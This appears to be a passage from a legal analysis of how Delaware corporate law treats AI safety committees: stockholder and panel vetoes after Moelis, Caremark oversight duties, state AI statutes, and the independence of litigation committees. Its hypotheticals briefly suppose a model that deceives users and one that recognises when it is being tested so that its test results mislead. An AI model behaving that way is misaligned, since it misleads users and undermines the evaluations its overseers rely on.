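The new section did not apply to the *Moelis* appeal. The Delaware Supreme Court relied on an older distinction between void and voidable acts when it reversed the decision on 20 January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026) reports that the ruling was unanimous. A void act has no legal effect from the start, and neither delay nor later approval can make it valid. A voidable act is effective until a court sets it aside, and the company can fix it or defend it by showing that the challenger waited too long.

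Laster had treated the Moelis provisions as void because he found that they violated section 141(a). Potter Anderson's *W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* recounts that the justices instead asked whether the challenger had shown that the company had no lawful way to reach the same arrangement. The challenger had not shown this, because the company could have put each provision in its certificate. The provisions were therefore at most voidable.

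That made the pension fund's claim subject to the usual three-year limit, which ran from the signing of the agreement in 2014. The court treated the signing as a single act with lasting effects, rejecting the fund's argument that the wrong to stockholders continued for as long as the agreement stayed in force. It presumed that the fund's delay of almost nine years had harmed the company. It did not decide whether the eighteen approval rights violated section 141(a).

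Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time Barred* (2026) predicts that the ruling will make it harder for stockholders to attack such agreements on their face. A similar case against BRP Group ended the same way in May 2026, after the plaintiff conceded that the provisions were only voidable. A stockholder who objects to a safety veto should therefore assume that the three years to sue begin when the company signs the agreement, not when someone first uses the veto. Once the three years have passed, the holder of the veto is much safer from a claim that the agreement was invalid all along, but could still face a claim over a later use of the veto, because that would be a separate act.

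Section 122(18) lets a contract do roughly what a certificate could do. If Laster is right in *Dollens* that the justices now read the certificate's reach very broadly, the court's test has probably also expanded what stockholder contracts can do.

### A veto for a stockholder, a panel or an insurer

Suppose the company in the running example wants to give someone other than its safety committee a veto over the disputed model. A stockholder's veto is the easiest to protect. The safest arrangement a company can create itself is a certificate provision that gives a class of shares a vote on releases and on any amendment or merger that would remove that right.

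A contract under section 122(18) is quicker because the board can approve it without amending the certificate, but it is a little weaker. If a later certificate amendment conflicts with the contract, the statute's wording suggests that the veto becomes unenforceable. The investor should therefore also insist on a right to approve certificate amendments.

An outside panel with no shares would find it harder to secure a binding veto, because section 122(18) does not cover its contract with the company. According to the Delaware General Assembly's synopsis, companies can still make similar promises to non-stockholders under their general contracting power in section 122(13). But section 122(13) does not set aside section 141(a), so a court could still apply the *Moelis* test. The contract would do badly on that test because, although the company might pay the panel's members a fee, control over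 releases would be the whole purpose of the deal, and the panel would want that control to last. If the contract also appointed the panel as the company's agent, the *Grimes* line of cases would apply too.

The company could make the panel's veto binding by naming the panel in the certificate. It could also sell the panel a share and sign a contract with it under section 122(18), though a court might then ask whether the panel was really bargaining as a stockholder. Alternatively, an existing investor could get the company to promise to seek the panel's approval, and enforce that promise itself. That seems better if the panel's members want to stay independent, because they would not need to own part of the company they are judging.

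The January ruling gives some help to a company that has already granted a panel a veto in a contract of doubtful validity. Because the company could have put the same veto in its certificate, the contract is probably voidable rather than void, and a stockholder who waits too long may lose the right to challenge it. The ruling does not settle whether the company itself could still raise the defect if the panel sued to enforce the veto.

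An insurer would normally have a commercial contract. A policy might cover the company's liability for harm from its models, provided that the insurer's testers clear each release. The company would pay a premium for a year's cover, and the testing condition would protect the insurer from a risk it did not price. The closest comparison in *Moelis* is a loan agreement that treats paying a dividend as a default. That also restricts a board decision, but Laster regarded it as legitimate protection for a lender. An insurer's refusal would seldom stop a launch, however, because the company could release the model without cover.

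Whether a regulator's veto binds the board depends on where the veto comes from. If a statute lets a public authority block a model, corporate law doesn't stand in the way, since directors can only manage the company within the law. A statutory veto is stronger than any a company can write for itself, but a company cannot create one. If the veto comes only from a settlement with the regulator, the courts may have to decide whether the contract is an outside bargain or a governance arrangement. It looks more like an outside bargain, because the company makes its promise to end a dispute. But the precedents behind the *Moelis* test concerned private deals, so the answer is less certain than it is for an insurer's veto.

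### Whether fiduciary duties offer a way out

Even if a veto is valid, directors still owe their fiduciary duties when they decide to sign, perform or break the contract that grants it, according to the synopsis of section 122(18). A court can set the contract aside if the directors breached their duties by agreeing to it and the other party knowingly helped. A stockholder might seek this if, for example, the directors gave a rival developer's affiliate a veto over every launch in return for personal favors.

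Directors cannot escape a valid contract just because they regret it. In *Moelis*, Laster quoted an earlier opinion saying that fiduciary status does not give directors "Houdini-like powers". If the directors agreed to the veto honestly and on good information, they would normally still be bound by it even if delaying the model cost more than they expected.

Some contracts contain an express exit, known as a fiduciary out. Goosehead Insurance added one in the settlement that Laster approved in *Dollens*. The company's founding holders had approval rights over major decisions, and the revised agreement lets the board act without their approval if it reasonably determines that its fiduciary duties require it. In most cases the board must first give the holders notice and a chance to be heard. The holders can challenge the board's judgment in court, so the clause only partly restores the board's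 discretion.

In a safety contract, a fiduciary out, which lets directors depart from the agreement when they believe their duties require it, could defeat the veto. If a company is running out of money, its directors may sincerely believe that their duties require them to release the model that would save it, and that is when the veto matters most. A drafter who wants a strong veto should omit the fiduciary out or limit it to cases where holding a model back would itself cause serious harm, such as by delaying an urgent security fix.

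A certificate provision raises this problem less often. In *Dollens*, Laster reasoned that a certificate which limits the board's powers also modifies the duties that accompany them. Directors cannot be at fault for failing to release a model if the certificate has taken that decision away from them. It is less clear whether the veto holder then owes duties of its own. The plaintiff in the *Moelis* appeal argued that whoever takes over a director's power must also take on the duties, but the Delaware Supreme Court did not adopt the argument. FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 350* shows that the legislature did shift liability for close corporations, which are small companies that choose a special legal status. Their stockholders can agree among themselves to restrict the board, and they then bear the liability for decisions they control. Section 122(18) contains no similar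 rule, but it doesn't excuse stockholders from duties they already owe.

### What a court could order

If the company ignored a contractual veto, damages would often be worth little. An investor whose shares rise after a reckless launch has lost no money, and a panel that owns no shares has an even weaker claim. The value of a safety veto therefore depends on the holder's chance of getting an injunction.

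Under the *Moelis* test, a right in a panel's contract looks more like governance if courts usually enforce it by injunction, and that makes the contract easier to attack. A right that leads only to damages looks more commercial, but the company can then ignore it and pay the damages. A stockholder avoids this problem by using section 122(18), which subjects the company to the remedies provided by the law governing the contract.

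Courts cannot enforce some promises by injunction. The synopsis gives the example of an action that needs a stockholder vote under the corporation statute. If the stockholders vote no, a court cannot order the company to go ahead. Releasing a model needs no such vote, and an order to hold a model back is simpler than an order to make a company do something. A judge could still refuse or limit such an order on grounds of fairness, particularly if the directors had breached their duties when they agreed to the veto.

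How quickly the holder can act may matter more than legal doctrine. In the running example, the chief executive wants to ship next week. If the holder learns of the launch from the news, a court can still order the company to withdraw the model from its own servers. But if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, no order can retrieve every copy. A useful contract would require the company to give the holder advance notice of each release and access to the test results, and to wait while a judge considers an urgent application. It should also record the parties' agreement that money would be an inadequate remedy, though a judge would not have to accept that.

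### The argument over section 122(18)

Defenders of the section think the Court of Chancery had unsettled a common practice. According to Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations*, the *Moelis* ruling led many companies and investors to doubt agreements they already had. Richards, Layton & Finger (2024) described the section's main purpose as removing "the taint of facial invalidity" from such agreements. The legislature relies on fiduciary duty to address abuse, which lets a judge look at what the parties actually did. An earlier Chancery opinion, *Sample v. Morgan* (2007), had favored the same approach. It upheld a company's promise not to issue shares for five years without an investor's consent, reasoning that companies need to be able to make credible commitments.

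Critics object to how much Section 122(18) lets a board give away. The DealLawyers blog, in *Stockholders Agreements* (2026), called the amendments significant and controversial. In a LinkedIn post, *What Do You See In Section 122(18)?*, Laster observed that the text lets a company promise what current or future stockholders will do, apparently even if they never signed the contract. According to the synopsis, only the company is liable if those stockholders do otherwise. That partly addresses his point, but the company's other stockholders would still bear the cost of any damages.

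*Dollens* illustrates the broader worry that contractual approval rights can protect their holders' interests. The Goosehead founders and their fellow holders kept their approval rights as long as they owned 10% of the common stock. In 2022 the company made the founders' thirty-year-old son its chief financial officer, and the public shares fell by more than 21% in a day. Public stockholders could do little because the contract gave the holders a say over senior appointments and the right to nominate a majority of the board. An investor with a stake in a competitor could similarly use a safety veto to delay a sound product.

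The critics have the better argument about transparency. A certificate is a public filing, and amending it normally takes a stockholder vote, while a private company can sign a contract under section 122(18) without telling the public or most of its investors. An investor who wants faster releases can equally use the section to bargain for a promise that the company will ship a model by a certain date, and a safety committee that depends on a board resolution could not cancel it. A company can guard against this by stating in its certificate that it has no power to make such contracts.

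## Does the duty of oversight force a board to listen to its safety committee?

A safety committee without a veto can still appeal to the directors' duty of oversight, but that duty seldom requires the board to follow the committee's advice. The main exception is when the committee warns that the company is about to break the law, and new AI safety statutes make such warnings more likely.

### Two ways to breach the duty

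The duty of oversight is also called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 Court of Chancery opinion about the health care company Caremark International. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors can breach it by completely failing to set up any reporting or control system, or by having a system but consciously failing to monitor it, so that they never learn of problems that need their attention. Plaintiffs usually argue the second kind of breach by pointing to red flags, which are warnings so clear that a director who ignores them may be acting in bad faith.

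Under either branch, a plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. A board can overlook serious problems without acting in bad faith. In *Stone*, the court dismissed the claim even though the bank had been fined $50 million for violating the Bank Secrecy Act.

Bad faith matters because it turns poor supervision into disloyalty, which an exculpation clause cannot excuse. Judges also distrust hindsight, because once a product has killed someone, it is easy to pick out the memo the board should have taken seriously. Directors who honestly try to oversee the company are therefore not liable even if they are grossly negligent, as Zurn (2026) explained in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.

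### What the boards had and what they lacked

In each leading case, the court had to decide only whether the lawsuit could continue, so it assumed the plaintiffs' specific allegations were true.

Blue Bell Creameries made almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015 a listeria outbreak linked to its products killed three people. The company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) described years of warnings to management. Inspectors had found condensation dripping into cartons, and ten tests in 2014 came back positive for listeria. The directors apparently heard none of this, and the only mention of sanitation in their 2014 minutes was that an outside audit had gone well.

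Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring management to report on it. The Court of Chancery had dismissed the claim because the company had a sanitation manual, outside monitoring and regular reports on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. Strine wrote that directors must at least try to set up a reasonable board-level reporting system, and that the court was not judging how well such a system worked. Blue Bell's directors had apparently made no effort to find out whether the company's one product was safe to eat. A court could draw a similar inference about an AI developer whose board had no way of hearing about the dangers of its main model.

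Clovis Oncology had a better oversight system on paper. The company had no drugs on the market, and its prospects depended largely on a lung cancer drug called Roci. A board committee oversaw compliance with Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, and the directors reviewed Roci's clinical trial at every meeting. Slights (2019) therefore found no breach under the first branch in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*.

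Slights did let the claim proceed under the second branch. Under the trial's protocol, a tumor counted as having responded only if a later scan confirmed it. Management publicized a response rate of about 60% from data in which the confirmed rate was 40%. Slides for the board marked some results as "unconfirmed", and the directors, many of them experts in the field, did nothing. Slights declined, at that stage, to accept that they had reasonably relied on management under section 141(e). But he warned that the plaintiffs might struggle to prove that the board's failure had caused the loss, since the drug may not have worked.

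The first Boeing case involved both branches. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Before the first crash, the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety. According to The D&O Diary (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn found that the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged that the directors set up no safety oversight before the first crash and ignored red flags between the two crashes.

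Zurn acknowledged that the passengers and their families were the primary victims, but said that corporate law "recognizes another set of victims", namely Boeing and its stockholders (Fortune, 2021). The duty of oversight protects the corporation, so a danger to the public matters in these cases because of the harm it may do to the company. A safety committee that wants legal leverage should therefore tell the board how a dangerous release could harm the business as well as everyone else.

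### Officers who sit on a warning

Officers owe a duty of oversight too. Goodwin (2023) described the Delaware Court of Chancery's January 2023 ruling in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* as the first in Delaware to hold this expressly. The case concerned David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, who allegedly ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. An officer's duty covers matters within their own area and includes reporting important information to the board.

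An officer's duty of oversight matters most for a safety committee made up of employees, because its reports may never reach the directors. Suppose the committee warns the company's head of safety that a model is dangerous, and that officer deliberately hides the warning. The officer may have breached the duty even though the directors knew nothing about the warning.

In March 2023 Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors. Those directors could then decide impartially whether the company should sue Fairhurst, so the stockholders had no right to make that decision for them. This rule about who may sue ended the claim against Fairhurst, which was otherwise good enough to proceed (Duane Morris, 2023).

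### The Boeing dismissal of August 2026

Boeing's stockholders settled their first case for a $237.5 million payment to the company and many reforms. The court approved the settlement in March 2022. The board created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, and a new safety organization reported to that committee and to the chief engineer. Boeing also promised to keep at least three directors with relevant expertise and to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair.

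The new committee met at least twenty-three times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed airplane safety at every meeting. Directors received reports on safety risks, recent incidents, repairs and employees' complaints. Under the reporting system, they were supposed to learn of serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as practicable.

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. Boeing workers had removed four bolts to open the plug and fix rivets that were defective when the fuselage arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. They closed the plug without putting the bolts back, inspecting the work or recording the removal. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later identified ninety-seven alleged instances of noncompliance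 and capped production of the 737 MAX.

Stockholders sued twenty-five current and former directors and officers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026), they argued that a company should face stiffer liability if it fails again after promising reform. Zurn, by then a Delaware Supreme Court justice but sitting in the Court of Chancery, dismissed the case on 13 August 2026.

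The plaintiffs filled ninety-five pages with passages from board reports and argued that nearly every passage was a red flag. Boeing's lawyers replied that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and Zurn largely agreed.

A red flag must point to something similar to the harm that follows. Many of the reports described ordinary business risks, such as inexperienced workers and faulty parts that needed repair. Others concerned problems with no demonstrated link to the accident, including debris left inside aircraft, poor tool control and retaliation against safety inspectors.

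The missing record of the bolts' removal had a much closer link. The plaintiffs pointed to annual compliance reports recording that Boeing had received letters and notices from the FAA, but did not show that the directors knew any of those letters concerned removal records. Zurn refused to infer that knowledge from what regulators said later.

The plaintiffs' best evidence probably concerned "stamping", where workers certify a manufacturing step that they have not properly completed. The board's committees heard about it repeatedly. According to a 2023 report, the problem had stayed steady since 2021 and management's efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn nevertheless considered it an ongoing risk that management was addressing through training, clearer instructions and better data, and at most a yellow flag. A less deferential judge might have asked how many years of failed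 remedies the directors could accept before they had to step in.

The plaintiffs also argued that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. Their own complaint undercut this argument by showing that management had postponed production increases when problems arose. It also did not allege that the targets themselves broke any law.

Zurn warned that the plaintiffs' theory could turn extensive reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". If every candid report exposed directors to liability, boards would have a reason to ask for fewer of them. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Yim, Cohen and Weiden, 2026) describes the ruling as a retreat. It could also be read as a faithful application of *Stone*, since Boeing's directors had plainly tried to oversee safety.

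### Having a committee and following it

The four rulings on directors suggest that a board gains more legal protection from having a safety committee than from doing what it recommends.

| Case | Relevant board committee | What the directors heard | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Marchand* (2019) | None for food safety | Almost nothing about contamination | Claim survived |
| *Clovis* (2019) | One for regulatory compliance | Reports of results that broke the trial's rules | Claim survived |
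| Boeing (2021) | None for airplane safety | Little before the first crash, then clear warnings | Claim survived |
| Boeing (2026) | One for aerospace safety | Frequent reports on many risks and efforts to fix them | Claim dismissed |

A functioning committee largely defeats a claim under the first branch, because the plaintiff cannot say that the board did nothing to inform itself. Courts do not ask whether the committee did its job well or whether the board took its advice. None of the opinions describes directors overruling a safety committee, so they provide only indirect guidance on that situation.

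A committee's reports can also become evidence against the board. The Clovis directors had received information that made their inaction look deliberate, while a board with no reports at all would have faced a different claim. Directors take a risk if they try to limit their liability with a committee that meets often and reports on everything but never puts a stark warning in writing. Directors who arrange not to receive bad news are no longer trying to inform themselves, and officers who filter it out may breach their own duty.

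Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign clear responsibility for the most critical risks, have a process for escalating problems and keep a record of the directors' engagement. This is sensible advice for directors who want to avoid liability, but a safety committee wants its warnings to be taken seriously. If it lists an urgent danger as the twelfth item in a color-coded monthly update, a court may later treat the warning as one more yellow flag. A separate memo that identifies the danger, the likely harm to the company and the decision the board must make is much harder to dismiss as routine.

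### Why courts treat lawbreaking differently

A board may take large commercial risks but may not knowingly break the law to make money. In an opinion that Zurn quoted, the Court of Chancery wrote, "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." A judge has no reliable way to tell whether a launch was too risky, since even a sound decision can turn out badly. But the judge can measure legal compliance against a statute, which directors have no discretion to ignore.

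The best-known example is the *Massey* litigation, which involved a coal mining company. The plaintiffs alleged that the board was dominated by a chief executive who knowingly broke mine safety laws and put miners at risk to cut costs. In 2011 the Court of Chancery reasoned that directors cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly making it seek profit through illegal acts, even if they expect the profits to exceed the fines.

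Large companies break some rule almost constantly. Directors who know of a violation are usually safe from liability if they try in good faith to fix it. Boeing's directors, for example, knew about the stamping problem, but they also knew that management was trying to solve it.

The distinction is a problem for AI safety because many of the feared harms would come from other people misusing a model. The Court of Chancery considered a similar problem in *Bingle*, a 2022 case about a cyberattack on customers of the software company SolarWinds. It held that, without a legal obligation, how much effort a company puts into preventing crimes by outsiders is a question of business risk. The court did not rule out liability for ignoring a business risk, but only in an extreme case. So if no law governs a model's safety, the duty of oversight is unlikely to force directors to act on a committee's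 warning that criminals may misuse the model.

### When a safety policy becomes a legal obligation

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. As enacted, it requires companies to publish and follow a safety framework if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train the most computationally demanding models. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

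Under the act, a company's own policy can create a legal obligation, though the act doesn't require a board to obey its safety committee. Suppose a company promises in its published framework not to release a model above a certain risk score, and the committee reports that a new model is above it. Releasing that model may now violate state law, whereas before the act it would have breached only internal policy, which the board could waive.

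*Clovis* is a close precedent. The company chose its own trial protocol from several available, but the FDA would judge the drug by that protocol, so departing from it became a regulatory matter as well as a scientific or commercial one. An AI developer that writes its own framework is in a similar position once a statute requires it to follow that framework.

The wording of the framework then matters a great deal. OpenAI's former "medium" risk threshold left directors little to dispute. Under its later, looser test, a board that overrules its committee can say it honestly believed the safeguards were sufficient. SB 53 may therefore encourage companies to make vaguer promises. It also lets a company change its framework, but the company must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

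SB 53 also helps committees by requiring large developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report dangers and violations. Developers must share these reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. A board that receives such reports will find it hard to claim, as Blue Bell's directors might have, that nobody told it anything.

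New York's RAISE Act is less settled. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A committee's finding of unreasonable risk would then have been a direct warning that deployment would be illegal. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's approach, which relies on published frameworks and incident reports. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

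The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. One way they can show compliance is to follow the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, so a company that departs from it has not necessarily broken the law, but it may have to show regulators that it met the act's requirements some other way. A committee's warning should therefore cite the company's duty under the act as well as its commitment under the code.

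These statutes add to a director's exposure only while they are in force. If Congress or a court displaced the state laws, a warning about the same model might again describe only a business risk.

### No known ruling on AI safety

No Delaware court appears to have ruled on an oversight claim about the safety of an AI model. In June 2026, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis were still predicting how judges would apply the existing cases, in *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. They noted that companies often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does, which makes it harder to monitor it and to work out what went wrong after an incident.

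Matera's *Algorithmic Oversight* argues that AI does not change the need to prove bad faith, but does change the evidence. It mainly discusses companies that use AI to look for fraud, security breaches and other problems. If the software misses something, directors cannot have consciously ignored an alert that never appeared. But they may be liable if they learn that the software is unreliable and continue to depend on it.

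His argument extends to safety testing. A committee might tell the board that a model can recognize when it is being tested, so its good results mean little. This would show that the directors' reporting system may not be working, though not that the model is dangerous. Under *Stone*, the directors cannot consciously disregard that warning.

### One warning and three responses

Suppose the three-member safety committee in the running example warns the full board in writing that the model deceives users more often than its predecessor, and recommends against release. The company releases it anyway. The model causes a serious accident, customers leave, and a stockholder sues the nine directors for failing in their oversight.

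In the first version, the board meets, questions the committee and hears the opposing case from the head of engineering. It decides that limited access and close monitoring will keep the risk acceptable, and the minutes record why. A court would almost certainly dismiss the claim. The directors received the warning and responded to it, so at worst they made a bad business decision. The plaintiff would need evidence that the stated reasons were a sham, or that most of the directors had an improper motive.

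In the second version, the board never discusses the warning, and much depends on who received it. If the chief executive kept it from the directors, they could not have consciously ignored it, although the chief executive might be liable. If every director received it and the minutes don't mention it, the plaintiff has a real chance, but a single lapse may still look like negligence rather than bad faith. A general statement that the model is deceptive would resemble the yellow flags at Boeing, and the claim would probably fail. The claim would probably survive if the memo had predicted the particular accident and identified a legal duty that the release would breach. A recent incident of the same kind would also help the plaintiff, which is one reason OpenAI's 2026 security incident could matter to later claims.

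In the third version, the committee warns that the release would violate the company's published framework and therefore SB 53. The directors agree but decide that the launch is worth the fine. This version gives the plaintiff the strongest case. Under *Massey*, the directors have acted disloyally, so neither the business judgment rule nor an exculpation clause would protect them. The claim should survive a motion to dismiss, which would give the defendants a strong reason to settle.

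Real directors will seldom put such an admission in their minutes and are more likely to obtain a legal opinion that the framework allows the release. If they honestly rely on it, the third version becomes the first. A committee can ask the company's lawyers for a written opinion before the board votes, which makes it harder for the directors to seek a more convenient one afterward.

### What a lawsuit can achieve

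An oversight claim usually comes too late to stop a release. Stockholders seldom learn of an internal warning until something has gone wrong, and by then they can seek only governance changes and damages, which go to the company rather than to the people its product hurt. The first Boeing settlement, for example, created a real safety committee only after two crashes.

Very few Caremark claims reach trial. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the first involving a public company director was perhaps an $8 billion case against Meta's directors and officers in July 2025. The defendants settled on the second day of trial.

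The main procedural obstacle is the demand rule. The right to sue belongs to the company, so a stockholder must normally ask the board to bring the case. The stockholder can skip that step only by showing that the board could not consider the request impartially, for instance because too many of its members face a substantial likelihood of liability. Courts assess each director's impartiality separately.

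On the nine-member board in the example, the plaintiff needs to disqualify five directors. The three committee members gave the warning and voted against release, so they are unlikely to be liable. The plaintiff must therefore make a case against five of the other six, unless some of them lack independence for another reason. If only two of the six ever saw the memo, the claim will probably fail even if those two behaved very badly. A committee that wants its warning to have legal consequences should send it to every director and keep proof that it did.

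The plaintiff must also do this without the usual power to demand evidence. In the second Boeing case, Zurn held that the stockholders had to rely on the records they could obtain under section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute, according to *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). That section lets a stockholder with a proper purpose inspect certain company records before suing.

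Amendments in March 2025 narrowed that right. A stockholder must now describe the purpose and the records sought with reasonable particularity, and will generally receive only formal documents, such as board and committee minutes and the materials directors received in connection with board or committee actions. A stockholder usually cannot get emails and internal chat messages if the company keeps proper minutes, although a court can order more in exceptional cases.

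The amended list makes the records of board committees easier to inspect than those of staff committees. If a board committee formally votes against a release, its minutes and the test results it considered should be open to inspection. A memo from a staff committee may not be, especially if the directors never acted on it. A board that ignored a staff committee's warning could then be harder to sue than one that discussed it and left a record. A staff committee can reduce this problem by asking a director to put its memo on the agenda and have the board vote on it.

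Good records can also prevent a lawsuit, because lawyers who inspect the files and find an attentive board may decide not to sue (Ervine, 2026, *Duty of Oversight*). That gives directors a practical reason to discuss a committee's warning properly and write down their answer, even when they intend to reject the warning.

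## How independent must members be before their decision carries legal weight?

A safety committee can bind management even if none of its members is independent, because its power comes from the board's delegation. Independence matters when someone asks a court to respect the committee's decision, because judges give a decision much more weight when the members had no personal reason to reach it. Delaware courts have worked out what independence requires mainly in lawsuits against directors and disputes over deals with controlling stockholders.

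### A committee that can end a lawsuit

When the demand rule lets a stockholder sue without first asking a compromised board, the board can still try to regain control of the case by appointing a special litigation committee of directors who can judge the claim impartially. The committee decides whether the company pursues, settles or drops the suit, and the other directors have no vote. Delaware law has no clearer example of a committee whose decisions bind the company.

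The model comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981). In 1975 a stockholder, William Maldonado, sued ten of Zapata's officers and directors. By 1979 four of the directors he had sued had left the board. The remaining directors appointed two new outside directors and made them a committee. Its conclusion would be "binding upon the Corporation", and the board could not review it. The committee decided that Maldonado's suit and two related ones should end.

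The Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that the business judgment rule gave the company no power to end a stockholder's suit. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed that the rule only protects decisions that are challenged and does not create the power to make them. But the court found that power in section 141(a), and held that a board could delegate it even when most directors had a personal interest in the suit. A board on which most directors would profit from a launch can therefore delegate the launch decision to directors with no such interest.

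The committee's decision binds the board but not the judge, who reviews it in two steps. The company must first prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith, investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds for its conclusion. Real doubt about any of these facts defeats the motion to dismiss. If the company succeeds, the judge may still use the court's business judgment to consider whether ending the suit is in the company's best interests. Strine (2003) called this judgment "oxymoronic" in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*.

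Normally the challenger has to overcome a presumption in the directors' favor. Here the company carries the burden because, as Chief Justice Seitz explained in *Diep v. Trimaran Pollo Partners, L.L.C.* (2022), a conflicted board has chosen the people who will judge its own members. A stockholder who asks the board to sue before filing their own case concedes that the board can consider the request. If an independent committee then investigates and refuses, the business judgment rule protects the refusal.

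New York gives these committees more deference. *Auerbach v. Bennett* (Jones, 1979) concerned a suit over bribes and kickbacks of perhaps more than $11 million at General Telephone & Electronics. Three directors who had joined the board after the payments decided that the company should not sue. Jones held that a court may examine whether such a committee was independent and investigated properly, but may not reconsider its conclusion. He reasoned that judges know how to assess an investigation but are poorly equipped to weigh commercial and ethical implications. Chief Judge Cooke objected that the stockholder should have had access to evidence first, because only the committee and the defendants knew what had happened.

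The New York approach would suit a dispute over a safety committee quite well, because a judge could check whether the committee obtained the relevant tests and questioned the people who ran them, without having to decide how dangerous the model was. The opinion gives less support to panels of outsiders, because Jones wrote that, except in extraordinary circumstances, directors would breach their duty by handing a decision of this size to people wholly separate from the board.

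A company cannot always undo a litigation committee's decision by appointing another committee. According to Morris James' *Delaware Business Litigation Report*, one committee at WeWork sued the company's putative controlling stockholders, two SoftBank entities, for abandoning an agreement that included a $3 billion offer for WeWork's shares. A second committee then tried to drop the suit. In December 2020 the Court of Chancery applied a test like *Zapata*'s to the second committee and refused to dismiss the suit. Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Zapata To Assess New Board* reports that the second committee had failed to justify its investigation and conclusions. The court also thought it would be "fundamentally unfair" to dismiss claims that the first committee had authority to pursue.

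A safety committee could not count on similar help from a court. WeWork's second committee needed a judge's permission to drop the suit, but a board can take back an ordinary delegation and release a model on its own.

### How courts test for ties

Whether a director is independent depends on the decision at issue. A court first asks who has a stake in that decision, and then whether a committee member has a similar stake or is too close to someone who does. For example, a professor might be independent of a company's chief executive but still be unable to judge a claim against a fellow professor on the board.

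Strine faced that problem in the Oracle case. Stockholders accused four Oracle directors of selling shares in January 2001 when they knew the company would miss its forecast. The chief executive, Larry Ellison, had sold more than $894 million worth. Oracle formed a committee of two new directors and gave it full authority over the litigation. The committee's lawyers, whose independence nobody challenged, interviewed seventy witnesses. Its 1,110-page report recommended that Oracle drop the claims.

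Both committee members were tenured professors at Stanford, and three of the four accused directors had important ties to the university. One was a Stanford economist who had taught one of the committee members. Another, Donald Lucas, had personally given Stanford $4.1 million and chaired a family foundation that had given $11.7 million. Ellison's medical foundation had paid or pledged nearly $10 million, and he had considered funding a $170 million scholarship program there. The report mentioned only a few of these links, and the plaintiffs found most of the others during discovery.

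The committee's members were professors, and none of the accused directors could have had them fired. The committee therefore argued that its members were independent unless somebody dominated and controlled them. Strine answered that this test would treat a rich man as independent enough to investigate his own brother. People also act from friendship and collegiality, he wrote, and courts should not assume that directors have "unusual social bravery". The committee had to prove its independence, and Strine still had a reasonable doubt, though he did not find that the professors were actually biased.

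The university cases are especially relevant to AI companies, which may want academics on their safety committees and may also fund those academics' universities. Strine, who collected the precedents, admitted that Delaware's decisions had been less than consistent. In one case, a university president could not judge a chief executive who had pledged $10 million to the university and served as a trustee. In another, a president who had solicited a $25 million gift from a company's chief executive was not independent of him. But a gift of more than $1 million from Disney's chief executive did not create reasonable doubt about the independence of a director who was president of the university that received it.

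In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), a stockholder of Martha Stewart's media company argued that its directors were too close to her to consider a claim against her. The Delaware Supreme Court held that ordinary friendship and shared social circles were not enough to show this. Seitz later drew on *Beam* to frame the question as whether a member would rather risk her reputation than her relationship with the person under investigation. However, the plaintiff in *Beam* carried the burden because the case concerned the demand rule, and the court left open whether members of a litigation committee must meet a stricter standard.

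*Diep* shows that a committee can prove its independence even when its members have some social ties. An investment firm and several executives of the restaurant chain El Pollo Loco had sold about $130 million of the chain's shares before the price fell. One committee member, Carol Lynton, knew the family of Dean Kehler, a founder of the firm's parent, through their children, and there had been fairly small charitable gifts. Another member, William Floyd, sat with Kehler on a large nursing school board that met only occasionally. The Court of Chancery found Lynton's independence a closer question but held that the whole committee was independent, and Seitz, writing for a divided Delaware Supreme Court, affirmed. The dissent thought that members of such a committee should be "above reproach".

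Members can also lose their impartiality by announcing a conclusion too early. Strine contrasted the Oracle professors with the chairman of a litigation committee at HealthSouth, who had cleared the chief executive in a press release before the committee investigated. A safety committee member who publicly vouches for a model before seeing the test results would invite the same criticism.

### A committee that can reject a deal

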